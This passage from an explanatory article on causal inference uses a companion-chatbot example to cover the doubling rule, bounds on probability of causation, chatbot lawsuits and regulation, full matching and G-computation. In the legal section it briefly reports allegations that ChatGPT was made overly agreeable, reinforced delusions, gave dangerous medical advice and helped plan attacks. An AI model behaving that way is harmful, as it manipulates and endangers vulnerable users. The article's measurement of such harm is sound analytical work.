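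Ratios also give little idea of scale when the outcome is rare. A product that doubled a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have a risk ratio of 2 and a risk difference of 0.001 percentage points. With 100 million users, it would cause 1,000 cases. The number of cases caused is probably the best summary for weighing total harm against the cost of a rule, provided it comes with a time period and a number of users, because by itself it makes popular products look dangerous.

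The odds ratio for a whole population can also differ from the odds ratio in its subgroups, even when every subgroup has the same one. If a product raises the risk from 50% to 75% in one group and from 10% to 25% in another of equal size, the odds ratio is 3 in both. In the combined population, the risk rises from 30% to 50%, and the odds ratio is 2.33. Greifer, in *Estimating Effects After Matching*, a guide to a widely used matching program, therefore warns analysts to distinguish effects within subgroups from effects over a whole population. Risk differences don't have this problem. They are 25 and 15 points in the two groups, and the overall difference is their average, 20 points.

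### From group effects to individual blame

A regulator can act on a group effect, but a court often has to decide what caused one person's harm. Dawid and Musio describe a lawsuit in which more than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. They had to establish general causation, meaning that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then specific causation, meaning that it caused diabetes in the individual women. The court held that they had not established general causation for doses of 10 to 40 mg. It was willing to consider general causation for 80 mg, but found no proof of specific causation in the two test cases, and Pfizer won.

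The usual way to reason from a group to an individual is to use the attributable fraction, the share of cases among users that would not have occurred without the chatbot, as estimated from group risks. The users' risk is p₁ with the chatbot and p₀ without it, and the risk ratio RR is p₁/p₀.

Attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

For the users in the running example, this is 108/548, or 19.7%.

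Plaintiffs in US civil cases generally have to show that their claim is more than 50% likely to be true. The attributable fraction exceeds 50% exactly when the risk ratio exceeds 2. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter of a manual for US judges, explains that some courts therefore let a jury find specific causation when studies show that exposure more than doubles the risk. Some courts require a ratio above 2, while others accept a lower one with additional evidence. A new edition of the manual came out in 2025, and much of its epidemiology chapter carries over from the previous edition, according to Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026), a post on a law blog.

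Confounding could decide a case under the doubling rule. The crude risk ratio in the running example is 3.3, which gives an attributable fraction of about 70%, so a plaintiff whose expert ignored baseline distress would pass the test. With the correct ratio of 1.25, she and the other 547 users who became seriously distressed would all fail, although the chatbot caused at least 108 of those cases of distress. If the ratio were 2.5, all of them could win, even though up to 40% might have become distressed anyway.

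The rule also requires a good estimate of the ratio. *Causality and Association* (2007) mentions a proposal that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, and not only the estimate itself, should exceed 2. Green and colleagues add several conditions that a plaintiff's case may not meet:

- The plaintiff must resemble the people studied. An average ratio of 1.5 could mean a ratio of 1.5 for everyone, or a fivefold risk for 10% of people and hardly any increase for the rest.
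- The exposure must not interact with another cause. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 10 and asbestos by about 5, but together they multiply it by 50 to 60, so neither separate ratio applies to a smoker who worked with asbestos. Distress and chatbot use might combine in a similar way.
- The exposure must cause new cases and not just bring forward cases that would have happened later.

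Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, show how much the last condition can matter. They imagine soldiers exposed to radiation in a weapons test, 24 of whom develop leukaemia within 20 years, when 18 would have done so without the radiation. The attributable fraction is 6/24, or 25%. The radiation may have caused six new cases and had no effect on the other 18. Or it may have made every case occur five years earlier, moving six cases from after the 20-year mark to before it, in which case it contributed to all 24. Even with a perfect comparison group, a researcher could not distinguish the two possibilities, because in both there are 18 cases without the radiation.

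A chatbot that brought breakdowns forward by a few weeks would raise the same difficulty in a three-month study. This could matter for compensation as well as blame because, as Green and colleagues note, a defendant who only hastened a harm owes less in damages than one who caused a harm that would never otherwise have occurred.

### Bounds on the probability of causation

The probability of causation is the probability that someone who used the system and was harmed would have avoided that harm without it. Even setting aside the timing problem, group risks usually determine only a range for this probability. Greenland (1999), in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose*, writes that equating the attributable fraction with the probability of causation without qualification is one of the most common errors among expert witnesses, and that the error has entered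 court precedents and legislation.

To find the range, divide users of a given kind by their two potential outcomes. Let *a* be the share who become seriously distressed with or without the chatbot, *h* the share who do so only with it, and *b* the share who do so only without it, meaning that the chatbot protects them. Then:

p₁ = a + h

p₀ = a + b

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives h = p₁ − p₀ + b. The probability of causation is the share of actual cases that the chatbot caused:

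h / p₁ = (p₁ − p₀ + b) / p₁

A study can estimate p₁ and p₀ but not *b*, which depends on both potential outcomes of the same person. Since *b* can't be negative, the probability is at least (p₁ − p₀)/p₁, which is the attributable fraction, or at least zero if the chatbot lowers the risk. There are two limits at the upper end. The chatbot can't have caused more cases than occurred, so *h* is at most p₁. Everyone it harmed would have been well without it, so *h* is also at most 1 − p₀. Together:

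max(0, 1 − 1/RR) ≤ probability of causation ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

For highly distressed users, p₁ is 50% and p₀ is 40%. The lower bound is 10/50, or 20%. The upper bound is 100%, because 60/50 is more than 1. The table shows how 1,000 such users could divide at each bound.

| | Distressed either way | Only with the chatbot | Only without it | Well either way | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
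| Chatbot protects nobody | 400 | 100 | 0 | 500 | 20% |
| Chatbot protects as many as possible | 0 | 500 | 400 | 100 | 100% |

Both rows have 500 cases with the chatbot and 400 without it, so even a perfect randomised trial could not tell them apart.

If the chatbot never prevents a case in anyone, an assumption called monotonicity, then *b* is zero and the lower bound is exact. The probability of causation is then 20% for every highly distressed user about whom nothing more is known. Monotonicity seems doubtful for chatbots, since someone may get through a bad night because she had the app to talk to. Data can refute the assumption, for example by showing that the chatbot lowers the risk for some kind of user, but they can't confirm it.

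The more users the chatbot protected, the more of the cases that did occur it must have caused. If it protected 150 of the 1,000 highly distressed users, it must have harmed 250 to produce the same totals, and the probability of causation would be exactly 50%. If it protected more than 150, it would more likely than not have caused a given user's distress, even though the risk ratio is only 1.25.

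The doubling rule is therefore valid in only one direction. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) gives an example in which 30% of exposed people die, compared with 12% of unexposed people. The risk ratio is 2.5 and the probability of causation is between 60% and 100%, so causation is more likely than not. A ratio below 2 leaves open whether the probability is above or below 50%, unless the upper bound is also below 50%. The upper bound falls below 100% only when p₀ and p₁ add up to more than 100%, so it usually doesn't help with uncommon harms.

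Dawid and Musio show that recording a characteristic of the individual, such as baseline distress, can narrow the range by raising the lower bound. In the earlier example, the chatbot lowered risk from 5% to 3% for low-distress users and raised it from 40% to 48% for highly distressed ones. Among the 1,800 users, it would prevent 16 cases and cause 80, a net increase of 64 in a total of 504. An analyst who ignored distress would get a lower bound of 64/504, or 13%, while one who analyzed the two groups separately would get 80/504, or 16%.

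Knowing how the harm came about can narrow the range further. Green and colleagues note that courts may not need epidemiology when the mechanism is well understood or the harm follows closely on its cause. If a chat log shows that a chatbot urged a man to stop his medication the day before he relapsed, a court will probably learn more from the log than from a risk ratio.

A court also has to decide what to compare the chatbot with. If a highly distressed user argues that the company should have added the safeguard from the running example, the relevant risk without the defect is the 44% risk with the safeguard, and the lower bound falls from 20% to 12%.

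### What current law requires

Many legal duties don't require an estimate of a chatbot's effect. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI in their own courts. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that the suits allege violations of consumer protection laws. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. OpenAI replies that its age-specific protections lead the industry.

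State attorneys general can often win a deception case by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead, without proving that anyone was harmed. An estimate of the harm would still matter for deciding whether a claim of safety was false and for calculating compensation. The right estimand would depend on the allegation. If the company is accused of making ChatGPT too agreeable, the comparison is with a less agreeable version. If it is accused of hiding risks, the comparison is with honest disclosure, and the relevant effect is on people who would have used ChatGPT less had they known the risks.

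Such comparisons can be awkward. Dawid and Musio discuss suits in which US states sought to recover the extra health costs caused by tobacco companies hiding the dangers of smoking. If the companies had given honest warnings, more people would have quit and lived longer, which might have cost the states more. To make sense of the claim, a court seemingly has to imagine people who were healthier but lived no longer.

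Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Whether it did so in a particular case is a question of specific causation. A study of users could help show that ChatGPT can cause such harm, but it could only put bounds on the probability that ChatGPT caused any one death.

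California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, mostly regulates conduct. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a published protocol for handling suicidal thoughts. An inspector can check both without a causal study. The law also lets people sue if a violation injured them. To show that it did, they would have to compare the chatbot they used with one that complied with the law.

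The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things such as public health or safety. Developers can do much of this by testing models before release, and the Act does not prescribe an estimand. They must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines partly by whether a system directly or indirectly led to a death or serious harm to someone's health. Deciding whether it did requires a causal judgement about a single case, usually with no comparison group.

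In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor their companion chatbots' negative effects on children and teenagers. A regulator can open such an inquiry without an estimate of these effects, but the inquiry could reveal whether companies hold the records needed to produce one.

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, wants Congress to make companies take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harms to minors and publish safety evaluations. Under such a duty, a company might have to fix a chatbot solely because it gave dangerous replies in tests. A regulator that wanted to know how many children the fix had protected would still need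 the difference in harm among young users between the original and fixed versions.

### A precedent from drug regulation

Drug regulators already require companies to define an estimand before they run a trial. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards, adopted the E9(R1) guideline in 2019. It defines an estimand by five attributes, which a regulator deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot could fill in as follows.

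| Attribute | Choice for the withdrawal decision |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Starting to use the companion chatbot, compared with whatever people would do if it were unavailable |
| Population | Adults who start using it |
| Variable | Serious distress within three months |
| Intercurrent events | Count everyone's outcome, including people who quit or start therapy |
| Population-level summary | Risk difference, with the number of cases |

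Intercurrent events are events after the start of treatment that affect the outcome or what it means. The guideline's main contribution was to make researchers decide in advance how to handle them. Under a treatment policy strategy, researchers count a person's outcome whether or not the event occurs. A hypothetical strategy targets the outcome that would have occurred without the event, such as the risk if nobody had quit the chatbot. A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome, so a psychiatric admission counts as a case even if the patient never completes the final questionnaire.

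The treatment policy strategy fits the withdrawal decision, because some users quit or find a therapist, and the harm a withdrawal would avert is what remains after they do. A regulator investigating harm from uninterrupted use might choose the hypothetical strategy instead. The analyst would then have to adjust for the reasons people quit, which may include the distress the chatbot caused.

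## How full matching works

Once a regulator has chosen an estimand, an analyst has to estimate outcomes that nobody observed, such as how the chatbot's users would have fared without it. Full matching does this by sorting people into matched sets, each with one user and one or more non-users, or one non-user and one or more users. The analyst chooses a measure of similarity, has a computer find the sets whose members are most similar, checks that the matched users and non-users are alike, weights each person, and compares outcomes.

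The statistician Paul Rosenbaum introduced full matching in *A Characterization of Optimal Designs for Observational Studies* (1991). Hansen first tested it in practice in *Full Matching in an Observational Study of Coaching for the SAT* (2004), on 3,994 American students who took the SAT, a university entrance exam. About 12% of them had taken a coaching course. Like chatbot users, the coached students had chosen their exposure, and they differed from the other students beforehand. For example, their fathers tended to have more education.

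Simpler methods match everyone in the same ratio, so researchers must choose between close matches and using all the data. Hansen's matching of each coached student to one uncoached student removed 97% of the gap between the groups' average propensity scores, but it left out most of the uncoached students. Matching each coached student to three uncoached students removed 74%, and matching to five removed 42%. Matching to seven used practically everyone but made no adjustment, because every uncoached student counted equally, as in a crude comparison. Full matching lets the ratio vary from set to set, so it used everyone and still removed 99%.

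### Seven people matched by hand

Suppose three users have propensity scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and four non-users have scores of 0.1, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.65. The distance between a user and a non-user is the difference between their scores.

| | Non-user 0.1 | Non-user 0.15 | Non-user 0.25 | Non-user 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| User 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
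| User 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The best full matching has two sets. One holds the user at 0.2 with the non-users at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25, and the other holds the users at 0.6 and 0.7 with the non-user at 0.65. The distances add up to 0.30, and the largest is 0.10.

No other way of grouping all seven people has a smaller total distance. Each of the three low-scoring non-users must be matched with a user, and the nearest user has a score of 0.2, so these matches add up to at least 0.20. Each of the two high-scoring users must be matched with a non-user, and the nearest non-user has a score of 0.65, so these matches add up to at least 0.10. Matching a high-scoring user with a low-scoring non-user would give both of them a match, but their scores differ by at least 0.35, which is already more than the combined total of 0.30.

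The best one-to-one matching pairs the user at 0.2 with the non-user at 0.15, 0.6 with 0.25, and 0.7 with 0.65. The gaps total 0.45, the largest is 0.35, and the matching drops the non-user at 0.1. The largest gap arises because the non-user at 0.65 is the closest match for both high-scoring users but can be paired with only one of them.

Many analysts use a greedy procedure instead of looking for the best pairs. It goes down the list of users and gives each one the nearest non-user still available. Here it would give the non-user at 0.65 to the user at 0.6, leaving the user at 0.7 with a gap of at least 0.45. If the user at 0.7 came first on the list, the result would be different. *Instability of estimation results based on caliper matching with propensity scores* notes that the estimated effect from a common version of this procedure depends on the order of matching.

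### Why some full matching is always best

Rosenbaum proved that, for a given distance, some full matching is always among the best ways to divide users and non-users into groups. The proof is short if "best" means the smallest total distance between users and non-users in the same group. If a group has at least two users and at least two non-users, moving one of each into a new group removes some comparisons and adds none, so the total can't go up. Repeating this until every group has only one user or only one non-user produces a full matching. The same argument works if "best" means making the largest distance within any group as small as possible. Rosenbaum used a weighted average of the distances, for which the proof takes a little more work.

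The result depends on the distance the analyst chooses. Hansen used the difference in the logit of the propensity score, ln(p/(1 − p)), which puts scores of 0.01 and 0.02 much further apart than scores of 0.50 and 0.51. Another common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which compares people on the characteristics themselves, measured in standard deviations and corrected for correlations between them. An analyst can also forbid some matches by making their distance infinite. Hansen did this for students who differed in race category or in their father's level of education.

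With thousands of people, there are too many possible groupings to list. *Optimal Full Matching and Related Designs via Network Flows* (Hansen and Klopfer, 2006) instead treats matching as a minimum-cost flow problem, which is the problem of finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. In the seven-person example, each user starts with four units of goods, enough to send one to each of the four non-users. The cost of sending a unit to a non-user is the distance between the two people, and each link can carry only one unit. Every user must send at least one unit to a non-user and can discard the rest at zero cost, and every non-user must receive at least one unit.

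The solution with the smallest total distance sends three units from the user at 0.2 to the low-scoring non-users and one unit from each of the other users to the non-user at 0.65. Its total distance is 0.30, and the people linked by these units form the matched sets. Such a solution never links two users and two non-users in a chain, because removing the middle link would reduce the total distance and still leave everyone with a partner.

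### Weights

The estimand determines the weights. To estimate the average outcome if everyone used the chatbot, the analyst assigns all *t + u* people in a set of *t* users and *u* non-users the average outcome of the *t* users. Each user's outcome therefore counts (t + u)/t times. By the same reasoning, each non-user's outcome counts (t + u)/u times in the estimate of the average outcome if no one used it.

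To estimate the effect on users, the analyst needs to fill in missing outcomes only for the *t* users. Each user's outcome counts once, and each non-user's outcome counts *t*/*u* times.

| Estimand | Weight of a user | Weight of a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| ATE | (t + u)/t | (t + u)/u |
| Effect on users (ATT) | 1 | t/u |
| Effect on non-users (ATU) | u/t | 1 |

The estimate is the weighted average outcome among users minus the weighted average among non-users. In the seven-person example, the weights are as follows.

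| Person | ATE weight | ATT weight |
|---|---|---|
| User 0.2 | 4 | 1 |
| Non-users 0.1, 0.15 and 0.25 | 1.33 each | 0.33 each |
| Users 0.6 and 0.7 | 1.5 each | 1 each |
| Non-user 0.65 | 3 | 2 |

The ATE weights are easy to reverse. Chatton and colleagues print them with the two counts swapped, so that a user gets (t + u)/u. One way to check the weights is to compare them with inverse probability weights, which *Bootstrap vs asymptotic variance estimation when using propensity score weighting* gives as 1/e for a user and 1/(1 − e) for a non-user, where *e* is the propensity score. Replacing *e* with the share of users in a matched set, t/(t + u), gives the weights in the table.

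Another check is to ask who should count for more. *Generalized Full Matching* (Sävje, Higgins and Sekhon, 2017) gives the example of people with bad headaches, most of whom take aspirin. The few who don't take it need large weights because they represent many others.

In the running example, the swapped weights would give an ATE of 30.5 points, even further from the true 2.8 than the crude gap of 21.2. Chatton and colleagues probably made the error only in the text of their paper, since full matching showed little bias in their simulations.

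Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, because it then depends heavily on a few people. The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise average:

Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

With the ATE weights, the effective sample size is 7²/20.5 = 2.39 for the three users and 7²/14.33 = 3.42 for the four non-users. With the ATT weights, it is 3 for the users but only 2.08 for the non-users, because the non-user at 0.65 is matched to two of the three users.

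### The running example and limits on set size

In the running example, full matching divides the low-distress group's 800 users and 7,200 non-users into 800 sets, each with one user and nine non-users. It divides the high-distress group's 1,000 users and 1,000 non-users into 1,000 pairs.

For the ATE, each low-distress user has a weight of 10, each low-distress non-user has a weight of 10/9, and everyone in the high-distress group has a weight of 2.

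Risk with use = (800 × 10 × 6% + 1,000 × 2 × 50%) / 10,000 = 14.8%

Risk without use = (7,200 × 10/9 × 5% + 1,000 × 2 × 40%) / 10,000 = 12.0%

The difference is 2.8 points. For the effect on users, the low-distress non-users have a weight of 1/9 and everyone else has a weight of 1. The users' risk is then 30.4% and the non-users' weighted risk is 24.4%, a difference of 6.0 points.

These calculations assumed sets of one user and nine non-users, but the computer might form different sets. Everyone in the low-distress group has the same score, so every distance within it is zero and all full matchings are equally good. One of them puts a single user with 6,401 non-users and pairs each of the other 799 users with one non-user. The first user would have an ATE weight of 6,402, and the 800 low-distress users would have an effective sample size of about 1.6. The estimate for the whole group would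 depend almost entirely on whether that one person became distressed. To prevent this, the analyst can allow at most nine non-users per set.

The same thing can happen with real data. Hansen's first matching had one set with 161 uncoached students and a single coached one, and others with six coached students and a single uncoached one. Its standard error was only about 7% smaller than that of pair matching, although it used many more students. Hansen then required the ratio of coached to uncoached students in each set to be between half and twice the ratio in their subgroup, defined by race and father's education. This made the estimates more precise and the matched students only slightly less similar.

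With these limits, Hansen estimated that coaching had raised coached students' maths scores by 26 points, with a standard error of 5. The crude difference was 41 points. Hansen also reweighted the same sets to estimate the effect coaching would have had on uncoached students, which came to 3 points, with a standard error of 7. Many of those students had prepared in other ways, which may explain why coaching would have helped them less.

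### Checking balance

After matching, the analyst uses the weights to compare users with non-users on every recorded characteristic. The usual measure is the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation. In the running example, 55.6% of users and 12.2% of non-users are highly distressed at baseline, a standardised difference of about 1.0. With the ATT weights, both figures are 55.6%, so the difference is zero. Greifer cites evidence that further adjustment for a characteristic helps most when its standardised difference is still above 0.1.

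Matching rarely balances the groups perfectly. In the seven-person example, the three users have an average score of 0.50, and the four non-users have an average of 0.29. The ATT weights raise the non-users' average to 0.49, while pair matching would raise it only to 0.35.

If balance is poor, the analyst can change the distance, the propensity score model or the limits on set size, and match again. But good balance on each characteristic separately doesn't guarantee that the groups are alike. Suppose half of users are both lonely and distressed and the other half are neither. Among non-users, half are only lonely and the other half are only distressed. Both groups are 50% lonely and 50% distressed, so both standardised differences are zero, yet no user has the same combination of the two as any non-user. The analyst can detect this by also comparing how common each combination is in the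 two groups.

Small differences that remain after matching can also matter, especially in large studies. In *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) simulated a treatment with no effect and paired treated people with untreated ones on four characteristics. A standard balance test never detected a problem, yet significance tests found an effect far too often, and the error rate appeared to rise as the sample grew. Larger samples reduced the bias, but they reduced the standard error faster. The study covered pair matching, though Guo and Rothenhäusler expect much of the reasoning to apply to other kinds. They recommend using a model to adjust for the remaining differences.

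### Calipers and the estimand

A caliper is a limit on how far apart two people in the same set can be. It prevents bad matches by discarding anyone who has no partner within that limit. In the seven-person example, a caliper of 0.08 would discard the non-user at 0.1, whose nearest user is 0.10 away. All three users would remain, so the analyst could still estimate the effect on users.

Discarding users is a bigger problem. Suppose a fourth user had a score of 0.95. Her nearest non-user would be 0.30 away, so a caliper of 0.2 would exclude her. As Greifer points out, the result would then be the average effect on whoever was left, rather than the effect on users or the ATE. In a chatbot study, the excluded users could easily be the most distressed, who may be the people a regulator is most worried about.

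*Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) uses full matching without discarding anyone, so that every method it compares estimates the same effect in the same population. An analyst who uses a caliper should report how many users it excluded and what they were like. If it excluded many, the underlying problem is poor overlap, which changing the caliper cannot fix.

### Standard errors

People in the same matched set are similar, so their outcomes may be too. A standard error calculated as if they were unrelated can be too large or too small. Greifer therefore recommends standard errors clustered by matched set. To calculate them, the analyst adds up the weighted prediction errors within each set and then squares each sum, so that each set counts as one independent observation.

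An alternative is the cluster bootstrap, which draws whole matched sets at random, with replacement, and recalculates the effect, perhaps a thousand times. The spread of the results gives the standard error. Both methods need a large number of sets, so they would work with the 1,800 in the running example but not with the two in the seven-person example.

Statisticians have not always agreed on whether to treat matched people as independent. According to *Comparing paired vs non-paired statistical methods of analyses*, Schafer and Kang suggest doing so. Chatton and colleagues used robust standard errors, which allow for unequal weights, but don't mention clustering. Their standard errors for full matching were too small in small samples, although the lack of clustering may not be the only reason.

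### Matching millions of records

A chatbot company could have records on millions of people, far too many for the usual software. In tests by Sävje and colleagues, a widely used program for optimal matching took more than 25 minutes to pair 10,000 people and needed more than 40 gigabytes of memory for samples over 40,000.

Their alternative, generalised full matching, gives up the guarantee of the best possible sets in return for speed. It also allows more than two conditions, so an analyst could compare three versions of a chatbot at once. For users and non-users, it works like this:

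1. Link each person to the nearest person in the other group.
2. Choose as many starting people as possible such that no two of them share a link or a partner. Each starting person and their partner form the beginning of a set.
3. Put everyone else in the same set as the person they are linked to.

In the seven-person example, this produces the same two sets as the optimal method. In general, the largest gap within a set is at most four times the smallest achievable, for two reasons. Everyone has to share a set with at least one person from the other group, so no matching can have a largest gap smaller than the longest link in step 1. Also, any two people in a resulting set are at most four links apart.

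The method matched 100 million simulated people in about 15 minutes, using 17 gigabytes of memory. Sävje and colleagues still recommend the optimal method when the sample is small enough. The optimal method also gives the analyst finer control over the ratio of users to non-users in each set.

### The case against matching on the propensity score

King and Nielsen (2019), in *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, argue that matching on propensity scores often makes the groups less alike. People with the same score can be very different. If youth and distress both make chatbot use more likely, a calm 20-year-old and a distressed 60-year-old might both have a score of 0.3, and matching only on the score would treat them as a perfect match.

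King and Nielsen compare completely randomised experiments with fully blocked ones. In a completely randomised experiment, researchers assign people without regard to their characteristics, so the groups are alike only on average. In a fully blocked experiment, researchers first group people who are alike on every recorded characteristic, then randomise within each group. Matching on the score imitates complete randomisation, so it misses differences that matching on the characteristics themselves could remove. If the groups are already well balanced, choosing matches by score is close to choosing them at random. Discarding the unmatched people then leaves smaller groups, which differ more by chance.

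The main defence of the score is that these differences tend to cancel out. As *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups* describes, Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that users and non-users with the same true score have similar distributions of the recorded characteristics. If some sets match a young user with an older non-user, others will match an older user with a young non-user. King and Nielsen argue that a researcher has only one sample, in which the differences may not cancel.

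Part of their objection seems not to apply to full matching without a caliper, because they criticise using scores to decide whom to discard, and full matching keeps everyone. People with the same score can still differ, but analysts can reduce this problem by requiring exact matches on the most important characteristics and using the score only within those groups. Hansen did this with race and father's education, and found no significant imbalance on any of the 27 recorded characteristics in the main tests. The problem can't arise in the running example, because the score there depends on only one yes-or-no characteristic.

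The damage also depends on how different the groups were before matching. *Compensation incentives and heat exposure affect farm worker effort* used score matching to compare farm workers paid by the hour with workers paid by the amount they picked. The researchers judged the problem small in their data because the two groups started far apart and matching made them more alike. Their check was informal, but it fits King and Nielsen's account, in which the danger is greatest once the groups are already balanced. King and Nielsen also accept that scores have other productive uses. For a chatbot study, the safest course is probably to match directly on a few important characteristics, especially baseline distress, and check balance on the rest.

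### Matching before anyone sees the outcomes

A company accused of harming its users may suspect that the analyst tried ten ways of adjusting for user characteristics and reported the most damaging one. With full matching, she can rule this out for the matching step, because neither the distances nor the weights depend on outcomes. She can try as many matchings as she likes, keep the one with the best balance, and show it to both sides before anyone knows which users became seriously distressed. With G-computation, she can't fit the model without the outcomes.

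Hansen (2007) also describes matching as more transparent than purely model-based adjustment. A company's expert who doubts a matched set can look up the people in it and say what is wrong with the comparison.

Hansen and Klopfer used this approach in a study of whether a university gave women scientists less laboratory and office space than men. The people studied were experts at criticising research, and the findings could have exposed them to moral blame. Hansen and Klopfer therefore fixed the rules for matching before considering any data on space. They would compare a man with a woman only if they held the same rank in the same department, their total grants differed by a factor of no more than 100, and the grants they led by a factor of no more than 10. These rules excluded about half of the 886 scientists.

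Only one of the 24 departments showed a significant difference, with women having less space (p = 0.01). Fixing the matches in advance does not correct for testing many departments. If no department had a real difference, at least one of 24 independent tests would still give a result that extreme about a fifth of the time.

Hansen's SAT study also tested a disputed claim by two coaching companies that their courses raised combined scores by 120 to 140 points on average. The companies had taught at least 41% of the coached students, so a benefit of 120 points would imply an average of at least 49 points among all coached students, even if every other course was worthless. The upper ends of Hansen's 95% confidence intervals were about 37 points for maths and 11 for the verbal section, or 48 together. That is only just below 49, but the assumption that all other courses were worthless strongly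 favoured the companies. Two other matchings that also balanced the groups well gave a maths effect of 23 points instead of 26, so the choice among these matchings made little difference.

Ignoring outcomes makes it harder to choose which characteristics to match on, however. Loh and Vansteelandt (2020), in *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators*, point out that you can't tell how much bias a characteristic causes from how well it predicts exposure. Owning a newer phone might strongly predict using a companion app but have nothing to do with becoming distressed. Matching on it would then make the estimate less precise without removing any bias. An analyst who can't look at the outcomes has to rely on earlier research to decide which characteristics matter.

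The protection also ends when the analyst opens the outcome data. If she then uses a model to remove the remaining differences, as Guo and Rothenhäusler recommend, she could try several models and report the one she prefers. Greifer warns against this and suggests including the same characteristics in the outcome model as in the propensity score model unless there is a strong prior reason not to. The company and the regulator could agree on the outcome model in writing when they approve the matched sets.

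## How G-computation works

G-computation predicts a person's missing outcome from a model fitted to everyone's data, whereas full matching takes it from the other people in the matched set.

*A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies* (Robins, 1986) introduced G-computation to study workplace hazards. Robins was a doctor who testified in workers' compensation cases, where he had to say whether chemicals had more probably than not caused a worker's illness. Sick workers tend to leave their jobs, which ends their exposure, so the people with the longest exposures are often the healthiest. When Robins reanalysed the records of copper smelter workers exposed to arsenic, he found that arsenic had increased deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, two effects that standard methods failed to detect.

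G-computation is also called the "parametric g-formula" or "standardisation". Hernán and Robins avoid the term "G-computation" because readers confuse it with g-estimation, a different method. *Causal Inference and Survey Data in Paediatric Epidemiology* (2025) notes that G-computation is equivalent to standardising to the whole sample when researchers measure exposure only once.

### The formula

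Let A be 1 for a user and 0 for a non-user, and let L stand for the recorded characteristics. The average outcome if everyone had exposure *a* is then:

E[Yᵃ] = Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] × P(L = l)

For each combination of characteristics, the analyst takes the average outcome among people with that combination who had exposure a, and multiplies it by that combination's share of the whole population. The analyst then adds these products to get the result for exposure a. The ATE is the result for a = 1 minus the result for a = 0.

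The formula follows from the assumptions in three lines:

E[Yᵃ] = Σ E[Yᵃ | L = l] × P(L = l)

= Σ E[Yᵃ | A = a, L = l] × P(L = l)

= Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] × P(L = l)

The first line splits the population average into group averages. The second uses exchangeability, which means that among people alike on L, those with exposure *a* have the same average potential outcome as everyone else. The third uses consistency to replace the potential outcome with the observed one. Positivity guarantees that each group contains someone with exposure *a*, so there is an average to take.

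To estimate the effect on users, the analyst replaces P(L = l) with P(L = l | A = 1), the share of users who have those characteristics.

### The steps

With one yes-or-no characteristic, an analyst could do the whole calculation by hand. Real studies have too many combinations for that. Hernán and Robins estimate how much weight people gain when they quit smoking, using 1,566 smokers, 403 of whom quit. They adjust for nine characteristics, which have millions of possible combinations, so most combinations contain nobody. A model fills the gaps by assuming that risk or weight changes with the characteristics in some regular way. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

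1. Fit an outcome model to the real data, predicting the outcome from use and the recorded characteristics.
2. Make a copy of the data in which everyone is a user, and predict each person's outcome.
3. Make another copy in which nobody is a user, and predict again.
4. Average each set of predictions over all people for the ATE, or only over the actual users for the effect on users.
5. Subtract the second average from the first.

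For the running example, a suitable model in percentage points is:

Risk = 5 + 1 × use + 35 × high distress + 9 × use × high distress

The last term is an interaction, which lets the chatbot's effect differ between the two distress groups. For a low-distress adult, the model predicts a risk of 6% with the chatbot and 5% without it, compared with 50% and 40% for a highly distressed adult.

| Averaged over | Risk with use | Risk without use | Difference |
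|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 adults | 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50% = 14.8% | 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12.0% | 2.8 points (ATE) |
| 1,800 users | 0.444 × 6% + 0.556 × 50% = 30.4% | 0.444 × 5% + 0.556 × 40% = 24.4% | 6.0 points (ATT) |

Full matching gave the same figures because, with only two kinds of people and a model that reproduces all four observed risks, both methods average the same numbers with the same weights.

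The analyst can estimate the effect on users more simply by fitting a model to the non-users alone, using it to predict the users' risk without the chatbot, and subtracting that prediction from their observed risk of 30.4%. The model is needed only for the predicted risk, which is 24.4%.

In the smoking example, the predictions averaged 5.2 kg of weight gain if everyone quit and 1.7 kg if nobody did, a difference of 3.5 kg (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 4.5). The unadjusted difference was 2.5 kg. Hernán and Robins let the effect of quitting vary with how heavily people had smoked, but assumed it was the same for men and women who smoked equally heavily.

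### Errors in the outcome model

Leaving out the interaction can change the answer considerably. Suppose the analyst fits a linear model with a single effect *b* for everyone:

Risk = b₀ + b × use + c × high distress

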